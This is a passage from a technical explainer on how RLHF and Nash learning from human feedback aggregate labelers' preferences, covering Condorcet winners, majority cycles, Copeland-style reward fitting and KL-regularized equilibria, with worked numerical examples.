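The impartial culture figures mostly describe near ties. If 10,000 labelers choose their rankings at random, each win rate typically lands within about half a percentage point of 50%. A Condorcet winner then wins by margins too small to matter to most people, and a cycle is close to a tie among all the responses. The first assumption allows large majorities, so its 8.3% is the more meaningful of the two figures, though no one has evidence that labelers' opinions follow it.

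### More responses, fewer Condorcet winners

Both failures become more common as the number of responses grows. Under impartial culture with many labelers, a Condorcet winner exists 91% of the time among three responses, 82% among four and 55% among nine. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses at once.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under impartial culture (each labeler independently ranks the responses uniformly at random) with at least three labelers, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or one in 18. If a larger set of responses is divided into separate groups of three, each group independently has this one-in-18 chance of a cycle, so the probability that no group contains one shrinks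 exponentially as groups are added. Thirty responses contain ten such groups, which puts the probability of a cycle above 43%. With 300 responses it is above 99.6%. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also form among responses from different groups.

A cycle somewhere in the set need not matter to the trained policy. If the majorities run in a circle among three poor answers, a policy that always gives the best answer never encounters them. The absence of a Condorcet winner is more serious, and Liu and colleagues also calculate how fast Condorcet winners disappear. For a fixed number of labelers m, the probability that one exists is proportional to

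n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from factors that grow only as powers of log n. Here ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three labelers the exponent is −1/2, for five it is −2/3, and for large panels it approaches −1.

A rough calculation gives the exponent for five labelers. A response y loses to another if at least three of the five labelers rank that response higher. Suppose each labeler ranks about k responses above y. The chance that a particular response is above y in three given rankings is then about (k/n)³, so with n responses, y is likely to beat every other response only if k is at most about n^(2/3). A random ranking puts y that high with probability n^(−1/3), and all five do so with probability n^(−5/3). Any of the n responses could be the winner, which multiplies the probability by n and gives n^(−2/3). Ten times as many responses therefore make a Condorcet winner between four and five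 times less likely.

Sauermann established this rate in 2022 under impartial culture for odd numbers of labelers. Liu and colleagues extend it to populations that favor some responses over others.

### What the random models assume

The extension uses the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. Equal weights give impartial culture. The theorems require all the weights to lie between two positive numbers that don't depend on the number of responses.

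That requirement allows strong favorites. Suppose one response has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, so that 99% of labelers prefer the favorite to any given rival. With three labelers and 1,000 rivals, an average of 0.29 rivals beat the favorite by majority, so the favorite is the Condorcet winner at least 71% of the time. With 100,000 rivals the average is 29, and the favorite usually loses to at least one of them, because there are so many rivals and only three labelers.

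A larger panel would remove the problem. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so the population's majorities contain no cycle, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem for unequal weights arise because a small, fixed number of labelers judge an ever larger set of responses. The theorem is therefore much more informative about the votes of a small panel than about a whole population's preferences.

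The proofs also assume that labelers form their rankings independently. Liu and colleagues relax this by allowing some labelers to hold arbitrary, coordinated opinions, and show that Condorcet winners still vanish as long as more than half the panel follows the Luce model. In a panel of five, one labeler can be arbitrary, but the other four must still disagree at random.

OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, whereas two labelers with random rankings would agree on half of all pairs on average. When majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, two randomly chosen labelers with consistent rankings agree on fewer than two thirds of the pairs on average. With 73% agreement, therefore, not every triple can be cyclic, but some could be, because the figure is an average over many prompts.

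High agreement among labelers protects the Condorcet winner less. Suppose 51% of labelers rank C over A over B, 44% rank A over C over B, and 5% rank A over B over C. Two random labelers agree on 80% of pairs. C beats A by 51–49 and B by 95–5, but A beats B unanimously, so A's average win rate is 74.5% and C's is 73%. RLHF therefore favors A over C against the preference of a 51% majority, which does little harm to the population as a whole.

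Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that when every possible text is a candidate, no single summary of the French Revolution is likely to beat all others. They propose using the Smith set instead, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. Such a group always exists, so a method that stays inside it respects majorities even when there is no Condorcet winner. RLHF can fail this weaker test too. In the earlier example with three versions of C, it selected A, which lost to all three.

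### One label for each pair

The main reply to these results comes from *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, in which Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating many principles of social choice, because developers seldom ask two people to compare the same pair of responses. A second opinion on every pair would double the cost of labeling. They therefore assume that exactly one labeler judges each pair, though different labelers may judge different pairs and the labels for a prompt may contain a cycle. Under this assumption, they prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the Condorcet winner of the labels first whenever the labels have one, and that it reproduces a complete ranking if the labels agree with one.

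The result follows from the link between rewards and average win rates. With one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, so all wins are the same size and a response's average win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won. A Condorcet winner has won all of its comparisons and every other response has lost at least one, so the Condorcet winner has the highest average win rate.

A response that has won every comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry reward, so the theorem requires a small penalty on the size of the rewards. This penalty doesn't change the order of the rewards when every pair is compared equally often.

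The larger difficulty is that the winner of the labels may not be the winner among the people who could have supplied them. In the running example, suppose a randomly chosen labeler judges each of the three pairs, with a separate draw for each pair. A always beats B. The label for C against A favors C with a probability of 60%, and so does the label for C against B. Three outcomes are possible:

| Labels | Probability | Result of fitting |
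|---|---|---|
| **C beats A and B** | 36% | C ranks first |
| **A beats B and C** | 40% | A ranks first |
| **A beats B, B beats C, C beats A** | 24% | All three rewards are equal |

C is the population's Condorcet winner, but A comes first more often than C, even though the fit follows the labels faithfully in each case. Nearly a quarter of the time, the labels contain a cycle that does not exist in the population. Flipping a fair coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

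With one random label per pair, the average win rate still matters, because a response's expected number of wins is its average win rate multiplied by the number of opponents. This is 1.4 for A and 1.2 for C. The theorem removes the effect of the size of each victory in the data, but the size still determines how often that victory appears in the data.

Narrow majorities and larger sets of responses make a Condorcet winner less likely to win all its labeled comparisons. In the earlier example with ten responses, C beats each of its nine opponents by 52–48. If each pair is labeled once, C wins all nine comparisons with probability 0.52⁹, or about 0.3%. Even a response that beats each of nine opponents by 80–20 wins all nine only 13% of the time.

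Having one person judge all the pairs for a prompt helps. In the running example, C is then the winner in the labels 60% of the time and A 40%, with no cycles. InstructGPT used this kind of procedure, with each labeler ranking a whole set of responses. Xiao and colleagues' assumption permits cycles because, they note, they know of no requirement that labelers give a strict ranking. When a labeler does give one, however, the theorem guarantees only that the fitted reward puts that labeler's favorite first, and different people's opinions have to be combined across prompts.

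### When the reward model pools similar prompts

A neural reward model combines preference data across prompts. In the theorem, every response to every prompt has its own reward, but a reward model has shared parameters and treats similar prompts similarly. Developers need this because the model must score responses during policy training that no labeler has seen.

Suppose 100 prompts differ only in wording, and each has the running example's three responses and one random labeler for each pair. If the reward model gives corresponding responses the same reward, the 300 labels act as 100 labels for each pair. The pooled win rates are then close to the population's 100%, 60% and 60%, and the fit ranks A above C about 96% of the time, compared with 40% for a single prompt. Collecting more prompts with one label per pair moves the reward model toward ranking by average win rate and away from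 the case the theorem covers.

A model that could tell all 100 prompts apart would fit each set of labels separately. It would put C first for about 36 prompts and A first for about 40. This matches the labels, but the answers users get would depend on which labelers happened to see each of the nearly identical prompts. Real reward models lie between these extremes, and where they lie matters as much as the number of labels per pair. Dong and colleagues' work on embeddings also concerns which distinctions the model retains.

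### Fine-tuning with the five labelers' preferences

The fine-tuning experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues are an extreme case of pooling, because all the training data concern one prompt. Each of the 2,048 comparisons records one simulated person's choice, but the reward model trains on hundreds of comparisons for every pair of colors, so it learns the population's win rates.

They trained another copy of Gemma 2 2B with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a form of Nash learning from human feedback. SPO samples several answers from the current policy and, instead of using a scalar reward, scores each by the average share of people who prefer it to the other samples. An answer's score therefore changes as the policy changes. This training aims for a policy that no other policy beats on average, called a maximal lottery. The KL coefficient was zero for both SPO and RLHF.

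The table gives the approximate output frequencies, with red, green and blue in the roles of A, B and C.

| Simulated population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Two rank red > green > blue, three rank blue > red > green** | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| **The same people without green** | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| **Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle** | Green every time | About 33% each |

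In the first row, SPO gives the Condorcet winner and RLHF does not. Adding green changes RLHF's answer but not SPO's. In the third row, an exact fit would give all three colors the same reward, so chance differences in the fitted rewards determine RLHF's answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the choice of green as arbitrary.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the first row. With about 680 comparisons per pair, A's expected lead over C in total wins is nearly five times its standard deviation.

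The comparison favors SPO in some respects. The RLHF policy relied on a learned reward model, whereas SPO used the exact vote shares in the dataset. Any answer other than the three colors automatically lost to them, and one tenth of each SPO batch consisted of colors drawn uniformly, so the policy kept trying all three. SPO also trained for 30 epochs, against four for RLHF. None of these advantages would carry over to long answers, where there is no table of vote shares and a model has to estimate the preference between any two texts. The experiment shows that the two methods target different answers, but not how well either would reach its target on realistic data.

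### Measurements of cycles in language-model data

Research on models designed to represent cycles is a natural place to look for cycle rates. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds that one response beats another into a difference of scalar rewards and a second term that can represent cycles. The model computes the second term by giving each response a short vector and combining the two vectors in a way that changes sign when the responses swap places.

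They tested this model on cycles they had constructed from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings of four answers to each prompt on several dimensions. From these ratings they derived sets of three answers with cyclic preferences, and in some cases added a fourth answer that beats all three. Their model learned these patterns faster and more accurately than an earlier model with only the vector term, but these tests don't measure how often such patterns arise when people compare answers directly.

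Huang and colleagues also trained on 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and evaluated the result on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a preference model can pick the best of four answers.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley–Terry reward** | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| **Vector term only, best version** | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| **Reward and vector term, best version** | 57.6% | 71.0% |

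If cycles were common in the training data and mattered for the test, the cyclic term should improve on Bradley–Terry by more than the 1.7 points it gains for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one. Some of that gain may not come from cycles. The term is purely cyclic only if its vectors average zero. In one trained model, the unit-length vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the term could also express that one response is better overall. Removing individual components from the larger model sometimes raised its score by as much as 0.6 points, so minor design choices can produce differences of that size.

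The most direct measurement is in Xing's study of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The public dataset has 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing dropped ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then split each pair's log-odds into the reward part and the cyclic part described earlier. The cyclic part accounts for 4.2% of the sum of squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes.

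Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic part, so Xing simulated votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, in which the true cyclic part is zero. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and stayed below 3.5% in 95% of them. A share as large as the observed 4.2% had a probability of 0.008, so the data are unlikely to come from any set of scalar scores.

The effect in Chatbot Arena is small. By the same measure, the cyclic part accounts for 32% of the squared log-odds in the running example, with half a vote added to each side to keep the unanimous pair's log-odds finite. The best scalar scores for Chatbot Arena lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, part of which is noise, whereas the fitted rewards for the five labelers lose 0.16 bits. The finding also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted them as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to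 a probability of 0.06, and it disappeared when he also included pairs with few votes.

The 4.2% is not the share of triples that form Condorcet cycles. After accounting for the number of triples examined, Xing found none that stood out from noise. More importantly, the items are models rather than responses, and each win rate pools an average of about 200 votes cast by different people on different prompts. Averaging could cancel cycles that exist on individual prompts, or create a cyclic part that no single prompt has. The measurement concerns whether one number per model can describe a leaderboard, which is a different question from whether one number per response can describe the answers to a prompt.

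Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, use the Machine Deliberation dataset, which is better suited to this question because it records which annotator gave each judgment. One can therefore compute majorities and unanimous preferences and check a reward against them. A linear reward fitted with their method contradicts 16.12% fewer of these than one fitted with Bradley–Terry, so some of the Bradley–Terry reward's contradictions are avoidable. However, the figure only compares two ways of fitting, and since both rewards are linear functions of fixed features, some contradictions may come from the features rather than from how labelers' votes are combined.

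The closest estimate of how often the other failure occurs comes from Shirali and colleagues, who found that a different sampling distribution could change which answer has the highest average win rate on 9% of Pew survey questions. They used modeled win rates among fixed survey options.

### Where cycles come from

Condorcet showed that pooling people's preferences can produce a cycle even when each person has a consistent ranking. This happens only if people disagree along more than one dimension. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if the options lie along a line and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favorite in either direction. For example, if labelers disagreed only about the ideal length of an answer, their majorities would not form a cycle.

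The five labelers' rankings fit such a line, with C at one end, A in the middle and B at the other end. This rules out a cycle, but it does not stop RLHF from missing C. The cycle in the other version appeared when one labeler moved B to first place, ranking B over C over A. That ranking puts the middle response last, which no ranking that fits the line can do.

A single person can also have cyclic preferences if different attributes decide different pairs. Suppose a labeler prefers the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and otherwise the shorter one. Three answers score 9, 8 and 7 for accuracy, and each is shorter than the one before. If a one-point difference is too small to notice but a two-point difference is obvious, the labeler prefers the second answer to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. A labeler who added up accuracy and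 brevity with fixed weights would never produce a cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Huang and colleagues cite on this point, studied choices of this kind in 1969.

Xing proposes limited attention as the source. Besides the attention factors described earlier, his model adds to the log-odds a default tendency unrelated to quality, such as a liking for a familiar format. Attention factors alone can make Bradley–Terry fitting reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example with X, Y and Z, but they can't create a Condorcet cycle. They multiply the difference in quality by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so every majority still favors the better response.

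Adding a default can create a cycle. In that example, the log-odds are 0.4 for X over Y, 0.4 for X over Z and 2.0 for Y over Z. Suppose Z sounds more confident than X and Y, which shifts the log-odds of each comparison with Z by 0.6 in its favor. Y still beats Z with 80% of the votes and X still beats Y with 60%, but Z now beats X with 55%. The majorities form a cycle even though everyone would rank the three responses identically after careful study.

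Xing reanalyzed a perceptual task that gives evidence of uneven attention. In 31,854 trials with known correct answers, 25 participants chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. For the smallest difference between the bars, the least sensitive participant chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%, based on fitted curves. If annotators of language-model answers vary this much and judge different pairs, the log-odds for those pairs will not add up to zero around a loop. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at the option they are about to choose. Judging bars is far simpler than judging answers, so the size of these effects in annotation work is unknown.

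The three sources need different remedies, but we can't distinguish them by win rates. An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good, that two groups strongly disagree, or that the difference is large but hard to see. Xing proves that reward, attention and default tendencies can't be separated using comparison data alone, however much of it there is. Decision times can help. In the bar task, they carried far more information about the size of the difference than the choices did, and annotation platforms usually already record decision times.

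### What nobody has measured on deployed systems

None of these studies reports the share of a deployed model's prompts on which labelers' majority preferences form a cycle, or on which the response with the highest reward loses to another by majority. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, which is too little to estimate either number. Cycles would then appear by chance even if the population has none. If the population prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each with the same share p, then three independent labels form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), half the probability that two labelers disagree on a pair. At InstructGPT's 73% agreement, 13.5% of triples would be cyclic by chance, more than the share of true cycles under either random model for three responses.

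Measuring directly how often either failure occurs would require many people from the relevant population to judge every pair among several responses to the same prompt. About 100 labelers per pair would place a 60–40 majority two standard errors above an even split, but a 52–48 majority would need about 2,500. Even with 100 labelers per pair, four responses require 600 comparisons per prompt, while a single labeler's ranking provides six.

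## Training methods that select the Condorcet winner

If there is a Condorcet winner, some scalar reward ranks it first. For example, the reward can be 1 for the winner and 0 for every other response, even if the other responses form a majority cycle. A cycle only rules out a reward that agrees with every majority. So when RLHF misses the Condorcet winner, the cause is how the reward was fitted. A developer who wants the Condorcet winner can either change how the scalar reward is fitted or train the policy directly on pairwise preferences.

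### Fitting rewards to majority labels

Xiao and colleagues propose Copeland RLHF, which makes a small change to the data. For each pair of responses, the developers count the votes and replace them with a single label for the majority's choice. They then fit Bradley–Terry rewards to these labels as usual. The five labelers' votes become three labels: C over A, C over B, and A over B.

Every win rate is now 0 or 1, as with one label per pair. If all pairs count equally, a response's reward therefore rises with the number of majority contests it wins. C wins two, A wins one and B wins none. Social choice theorists call this way of ranking the Copeland rule, and it always puts the Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues prove that, when every labeler ranks every response, the method also reproduces the majority ranking if there is one and never reverses a unanimous preference.

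The sampling distribution μ can no longer change the winner. If C is the Condorcet winner, its average win rate W is 1 − μ(C)/2, because C's contest against itself counts as half a win. Any other response y loses to C, so its W is at most 1 − μ(C) − μ(y)/2, which is lower. Under ordinary fitting, A overtook C once B made up more than 20% of the samples. With majority labels and a small enough penalty on the size of the rewards, C stays ahead however often B appears.

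Majority labels also give different results from ordinary fitting when there is a cycle. After one of the five labelers moves B to first place, each response wins one contest, so all three rewards are equal, but ordinary fitting put A first because of its 80% majority over B. If there are also responses outside the cycle, Copeland's rule still selects from the Smith set, because each member wins more contests than any outsider. In the earlier profile where three versions of C formed a cycle above A and B, each version of C wins three contests, A wins one and B wins none. The versions of C therefore tie for first, whereas ordinary fitting selected A.

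The method has two drawbacks. First, C never loses, so no finite rewards maximize the likelihood, and the rewards depend on a penalty. With the penalty (λ/2) · Σ r(y)² and a weight of 1 on each pair, the rewards for C, A and B are 1.76, 0 and −1.76 at λ = 0.1, and 3.39, 0 and −3.39 at λ = 0.01. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the trained policy gives C 83% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 97% at λ = 0.01. Second, the method ignores the size of each majority, so a 51–49 majority produces the same rewards as a 99–1 majority.

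The second drawback is that finding out what the majority prefers can take many labelers. If the population splits 60–40, one random labeler picks the majority's choice 60% of the time. The majority of five labelers picks it 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. For a 52–48 split, the majority of five picks it only 54% of the time.

In the running example, suppose five people drawn at random judge each pair, with a new group for each pair. C wins both its contests 46.6% of the time, A wins both of its own 31.7% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 21.7%. If the same five people rank all three responses, C comes first 68% of the time and there are no cycles. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main limitation is that it needs more labelers and data. With only one label per pair, the method is identical to standard RLHF. Halpern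 and colleagues note that many prominent deployments already reduce multiple labels to a majority vote before fitting.

A reward model that pools similar prompts needs even more labelers per pair to select C, because pooling averages the majority labels across prompts and so ranks responses by average win rate again. If a majority label favors C with probability q in each of its contests, C's average win rate is q. A always beats B, so A's average win rate is (1 + (1 − q))/2. C therefore ranks first only if q is above two thirds. With three labelers per pair, q is 64.8%, so the pooled reward still ranks A first. With five, q is 68.3%, which is just enough for C to rank first.

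Xiao and colleagues also suggest different labels, intended to match the population's preferences instead of selecting a winner. For each pair, the fit uses the ratio between the shares of labelers who rank each response first. In the running example, 60% of labelers rank C first and 40% rank A first, so C beats A by 60–40, and the policy produces C and A in those proportions at τ = 1 with a uniform reference. These labels put the Condorcet winner first here, but not in general. In the profile where Y beats both X and Z but only one labeler in five ranks Y first, Y would get the lowest reward.

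### When the reward is a function of features

Copeland RLHF's guarantee assumes that each response can have any reward. Several theoretical results instead concern linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, such as the numbers in an embedding. A linear reward may be unable to agree with every majority. If it can't match both a 60–40 preference and a unanimous one, majority labels give no basis for keeping the unanimous one, because they record both the same way. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that no rule using only majority preferences can always respect unanimous preferences when the reward must be linear.

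In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether changing the reward model or the data can make ordinary loss-based training respect unanimous preferences again. Their voters are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each voter has a direction in the embedding space and prefers the response that lies further along it.

A more flexible reward model can still miss the Condorcet winner. This can provably happen with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. In the polynomial construction, one voter has two thirds of the votes and cares only about a feature x, and the other cares only about a feature y. Across most of the responses, y falls by about twice as much as x rises. The best reward on these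 responses is −x − y, which increases with x because y falls faster. Two further responses are almost identical, but one has slightly more of both x and y. Both voters prefer it, but the reward ranks it lower. With polynomials of degree two, the construction needs eight responses.

The second approach changes the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions of the embedding space equally and the two responses in each pair are always the same distance apart. The theorem also requires at least two voters with different directions. Equal coverage is not enough if the distances vary.

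For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation gives the fitted reward exactly. Let t be the amount by which the reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the other. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−t)) = −t/2 + log(2 · cosh(t/2))

The last term is the same for t and −t. When comparisons cover all directions equally, its total depends only on the size of the reward's weights, not on their direction or on the voters. The first term is linear, and its total is lowest when the weights point in the voters' average direction. If every voter prefers one response to another, the reward also ranks that response higher, so unanimity holds.

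The average can disagree with the majority, however. Suppose three voters care only about brevity and two care only about detail. The fitted reward is proportional to 0.6 · brevity + 0.4 · detail. If one response scores one point higher than another on brevity and five points lower on detail, three of the five voters prefer it, but its reward is lower. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this kind of failure occurs for a broad class of losses, even with ideal data. They also question whether agreement with the majority is desirable here. Agreement would require the reward to ignore detail whenever more than half the voters care only about brevity, and to switch abruptly to detail when that share falls below half.

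They report no experiments. They suggest rescaling the differences between embeddings to equal length, checking whether some directions are overrepresented, and then reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. These steps could protect unanimous preferences but would not make the reward select the Condorcet winner.

### Writing the majorities into the fit

Nasipuri and colleagues treat majority preferences as explicit constraints on the reward. A response's reward is a linear function of its features plus a separate adjustment, called slack. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous and majority preference holds by at least a chosen margin η. If the majorities contain a cycle, the program drops some of them, but never a unanimous preference. It sorts the responses by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drops the majority preferences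 that run against this order. A Condorcet winner loses no contests, so it comes first and the program keeps every majority preference in its favor. The reward with slack therefore ranks the Condorcet winner first, whatever the features are.

Unlike an earlier rule by Ge and colleagues, the method doesn't require voters to have linear preferences. It also needs only one linear program, while the earlier rule can need a number proportional to the square of the number of responses.

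A new response has no slack, however, so policy training can use only the linear part of the reward, which has no such guarantee. Suppose the only feature is length, and C, A and B have lengths of 1, 5 and 4. B is shorter than A because its mistake is a missing step. No linear function of length can produce the majority ranking C, A, B. The smallest total slack needed is 1.25η, all of it subtracted from B. Without the slack, the reward favors shorter answers, so it still ranks C first but puts B, the answer with the mistake, above A.

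Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalizes the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by the margin. They tested both programs on the Machine Deliberation dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 groups, or 2,000 statements, and represented each statement by 768 numbers. The table gives the average share of preferences that the linear part contradicted.

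| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear Bradley–Terry** | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| **Smallest slack** | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| **Slack and violations** | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Almost all the improvement comes from split votes, where Bradley–Terry fitting often ranks a pair against the majority's preference to improve its overall likelihood. But these percentages cover the same comparisons used for fitting. With 768 adjustable weights and at most 3,000 preferences per trial, a close fit is not surprising, and it doesn't show how the rewards would rank new statements. The study also doesn't report how often each method ranked a group's Condorcet winner first.

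### Nash learning as a game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a scalar reward. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response to the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is the share of labelers who prefer its response:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · p(y, y′)

The sum covers every pair of responses, with p(y, y) = 1/2. The method maximizes the payoff of policy π against its worst-case opponent π′. For a single prompt without regularization, the solution is a maximal lottery.

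If a Condorcet winner c exists, the only solution is the policy that always gives c. Its payoff against any opponent is the average win rate of c over the opponent's responses. Since c wins more than 50% of the time against every other response and exactly 50% against itself, this payoff is at least 50%, with equality only if the opponent also always gives c. Any policy that sometimes gives another response therefore gets less than 50% against an opponent that always gives c, so its worst-case payoff is lower.

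In the running example, a policy that always gives C wins 60% of the votes against both A and B. A policy that always gives A wins every vote against B but only 40% against C. Only a policy's worst result counts, so the size of A's victory over B does not help A. How often labelers compared B with the others does not matter either, because the payoffs contain only the win rates. In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found the same difference between RLHF and a method of this type.

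The proof uses only whether each of c's win rates is above 50%. The Condorcet winner would therefore still be the only solution if we replaced each win rate with its log-odds, or with +1 for a majority win and −1 for a loss.

A similar argument shows that a maximal lottery never includes a response outside the Smith set. If a policy sometimes gives such a response, an opponent can beat it by playing a maximal lottery over the Smith set. The policy's responses inside the set do no better than even against this opponent, and its responses outside the set lose to every response the opponent gives. The policy therefore gets less than 50% and can't be a maximal lottery. In the profile where RLHF selected A even though A lost to all three versions of C, the maximal lottery gives each version of C a third of the time and never gives A.

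### What the game returns for a cycle

In the symmetric cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. A policy that always gives the same response gets a third of the votes against the response that beats it, while a policy that gives each response a third of the time gets half the votes against any opponent.

No other mixture does as well. Against an opponent that always gives A, a mixture gains from its share of C and loses from its share of B, so it needs at least as much C as B to break even. Similarly, it needs at least as much A as C against an opponent that always gives B, and at least as much B as A against one that always gives C. All three conditions hold only if the shares are equal.

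Ordinary reward fitting also gives the three responses equal rewards, but the KL-regularized policy then matches the reference policy. Without a KL penalty, the game's solution does not depend on the reference policy.

The shares in an uneven cycle are less intuitive. After one of the five labelers moves B to first place, A beats B by 80–20, B beats C by 60–40, and C beats A by 60–40. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each response a share proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 60 points between A and B and 20 points for each of the other pairs, so C gets 60% and A and B get 20% each. If A's majority over B grew to 90%, C's share would rise to 67% and A's would fall to 17%. C would gain because B, the only response that beats it, would be a weaker choice.

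Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates don't affect maximal lotteries in any important way, but near-duplicates can, however similar they are. Suppose the developers add a paraphrase of C that beats the original by 51–49 and beats A and B as C does. The paraphrase is now the Condorcet winner, so all the probability moves to it from C. This hardly matters to users, who get almost the same answer, but it matters more for training, because a tiny difference in estimated win rates can completely change which wording the policy should give.

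### Reaching the solution by self-play

There are too many possible responses to list them all and solve the game directly, so developers train the policy against itself. In the version that Huang and colleagues build on, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(η · W), where W is the response's win rate against the current policy and η is now the step size. The round then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

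As in Brandl and Brandt's urn, A grows fastest at first, but C gains on it once B becomes rare. If the three responses start with equal probabilities and η = 1, C overtakes A after seven rounds, with a probability of 49% to A's 46%. C needs more than 50 rounds to reach 99%, because its 60–40 majority over A multiplies its odds against A by at most exp(0.1), or about 1.1, per round. If training stopped after five rounds, the policy would still give A slightly more often than C.

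In a cycle, the policy may never settle. When the shares in the symmetric cycle are nearly equal and η = 1, each round moves them about 0.5% further from equality, and they rotate among A, B and C about once every 65 rounds. The known guarantees mostly cover the average of all the policies produced during training. Huang and colleagues prove that the most any opponent can exploit this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, if the step size shrinks in the same proportion. Developers usually deploy the last policy, which this guarantee does not cover.

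### The effect of a KL penalty on the game

Practical versions of Nash learning also penalize departures from the reference policy. In the form that Halpern and colleagues describe, each player pays τ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy there:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/τ)

W(y) is again the win rate of y against π. The formula is the same as for the regularized RLHF policy, with W in place of the reward, but W depends on the solution π. The table gives the equilibrium for the five labelers with a uniform reference policy.

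| τ | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| **0.1** | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| **0.01** | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

At τ = 0.1, C is the most likely response, but the policy gives another response more than a third of the time. At τ = 1, A is slightly ahead. A leads whenever the policy gives B more than 20% of the time, which happens when τ is above 0.3/log 2, or about 0.43. Ordinary fitting has the same 20% threshold. The unregularized game is Condorcet consistent, but with a KL penalty the Condorcet winner may not be the most likely response.

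The same τ holds the policy closer to the reference in the game than in RLHF, because two win rates can differ by at most 1, while Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper limit. At τ = 0.1, the RLHF policy outputs A 95% of the time and the game's policy outputs C 64% of the time. Lowering τ moves the RLHF policy further toward A and the game's policy further toward C.

The result also depends on the reference policy. C's win rate exceeds A's by at most 0.1, so the game at τ = 0.1 can multiply the odds of C against A by at most e, or about 2.7. If the reference policy produces A three times as often as C, A remains the more likely response. The game therefore selects a Condorcet winner with narrow majorities only if τ is very small or the reference policy already favors that response.

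### The preference model inside the game

The payoffs in the game come from a model that estimates the share of labelers who prefer one response to another, because labelers can't judge every pair the policy generates. If that model uses a Bradley–Terry reward, Nash learning has the same error it is meant to avoid. The rewards fitted to the five labelers' preferences predict that A beats both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner under these payoffs and the game's solution is always to give A.

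One alternative is a model that reads both responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle, but it has to run on each pair, which takes 36 evaluations for nine responses instead of nine. Huang and colleagues instead run their model once per response to get a scalar reward and a short vector. To compare two responses, they add a cyclic term computed from the two vectors to the difference in rewards.

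For two-dimensional unit vectors, the cyclic term is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle produce a cycle, because each one is 120 degrees ahead of the next.

The cyclic term can also help when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier split of the five labelers' log-odds, the reward part alone ranks A above C, but adding the cyclic part puts C above A, as the majority prefers.

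Vectors without a scalar reward have the opposite weakness. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed vector dimension, there is some cycle for which these models can't also represent a response that beats every member. In two dimensions, a response beats only those whose vectors lie within the half-circle on one side of its own, and no half-circle contains all the members of a cycle. Two-dimensional vectors therefore can't represent a Condorcet winner above a three-way cycle, as in Liu and colleagues' four-response profile. Adding a scalar reward solves the problem, because the cyclic term is bounded and a high enough reward for the winner outweighs it.

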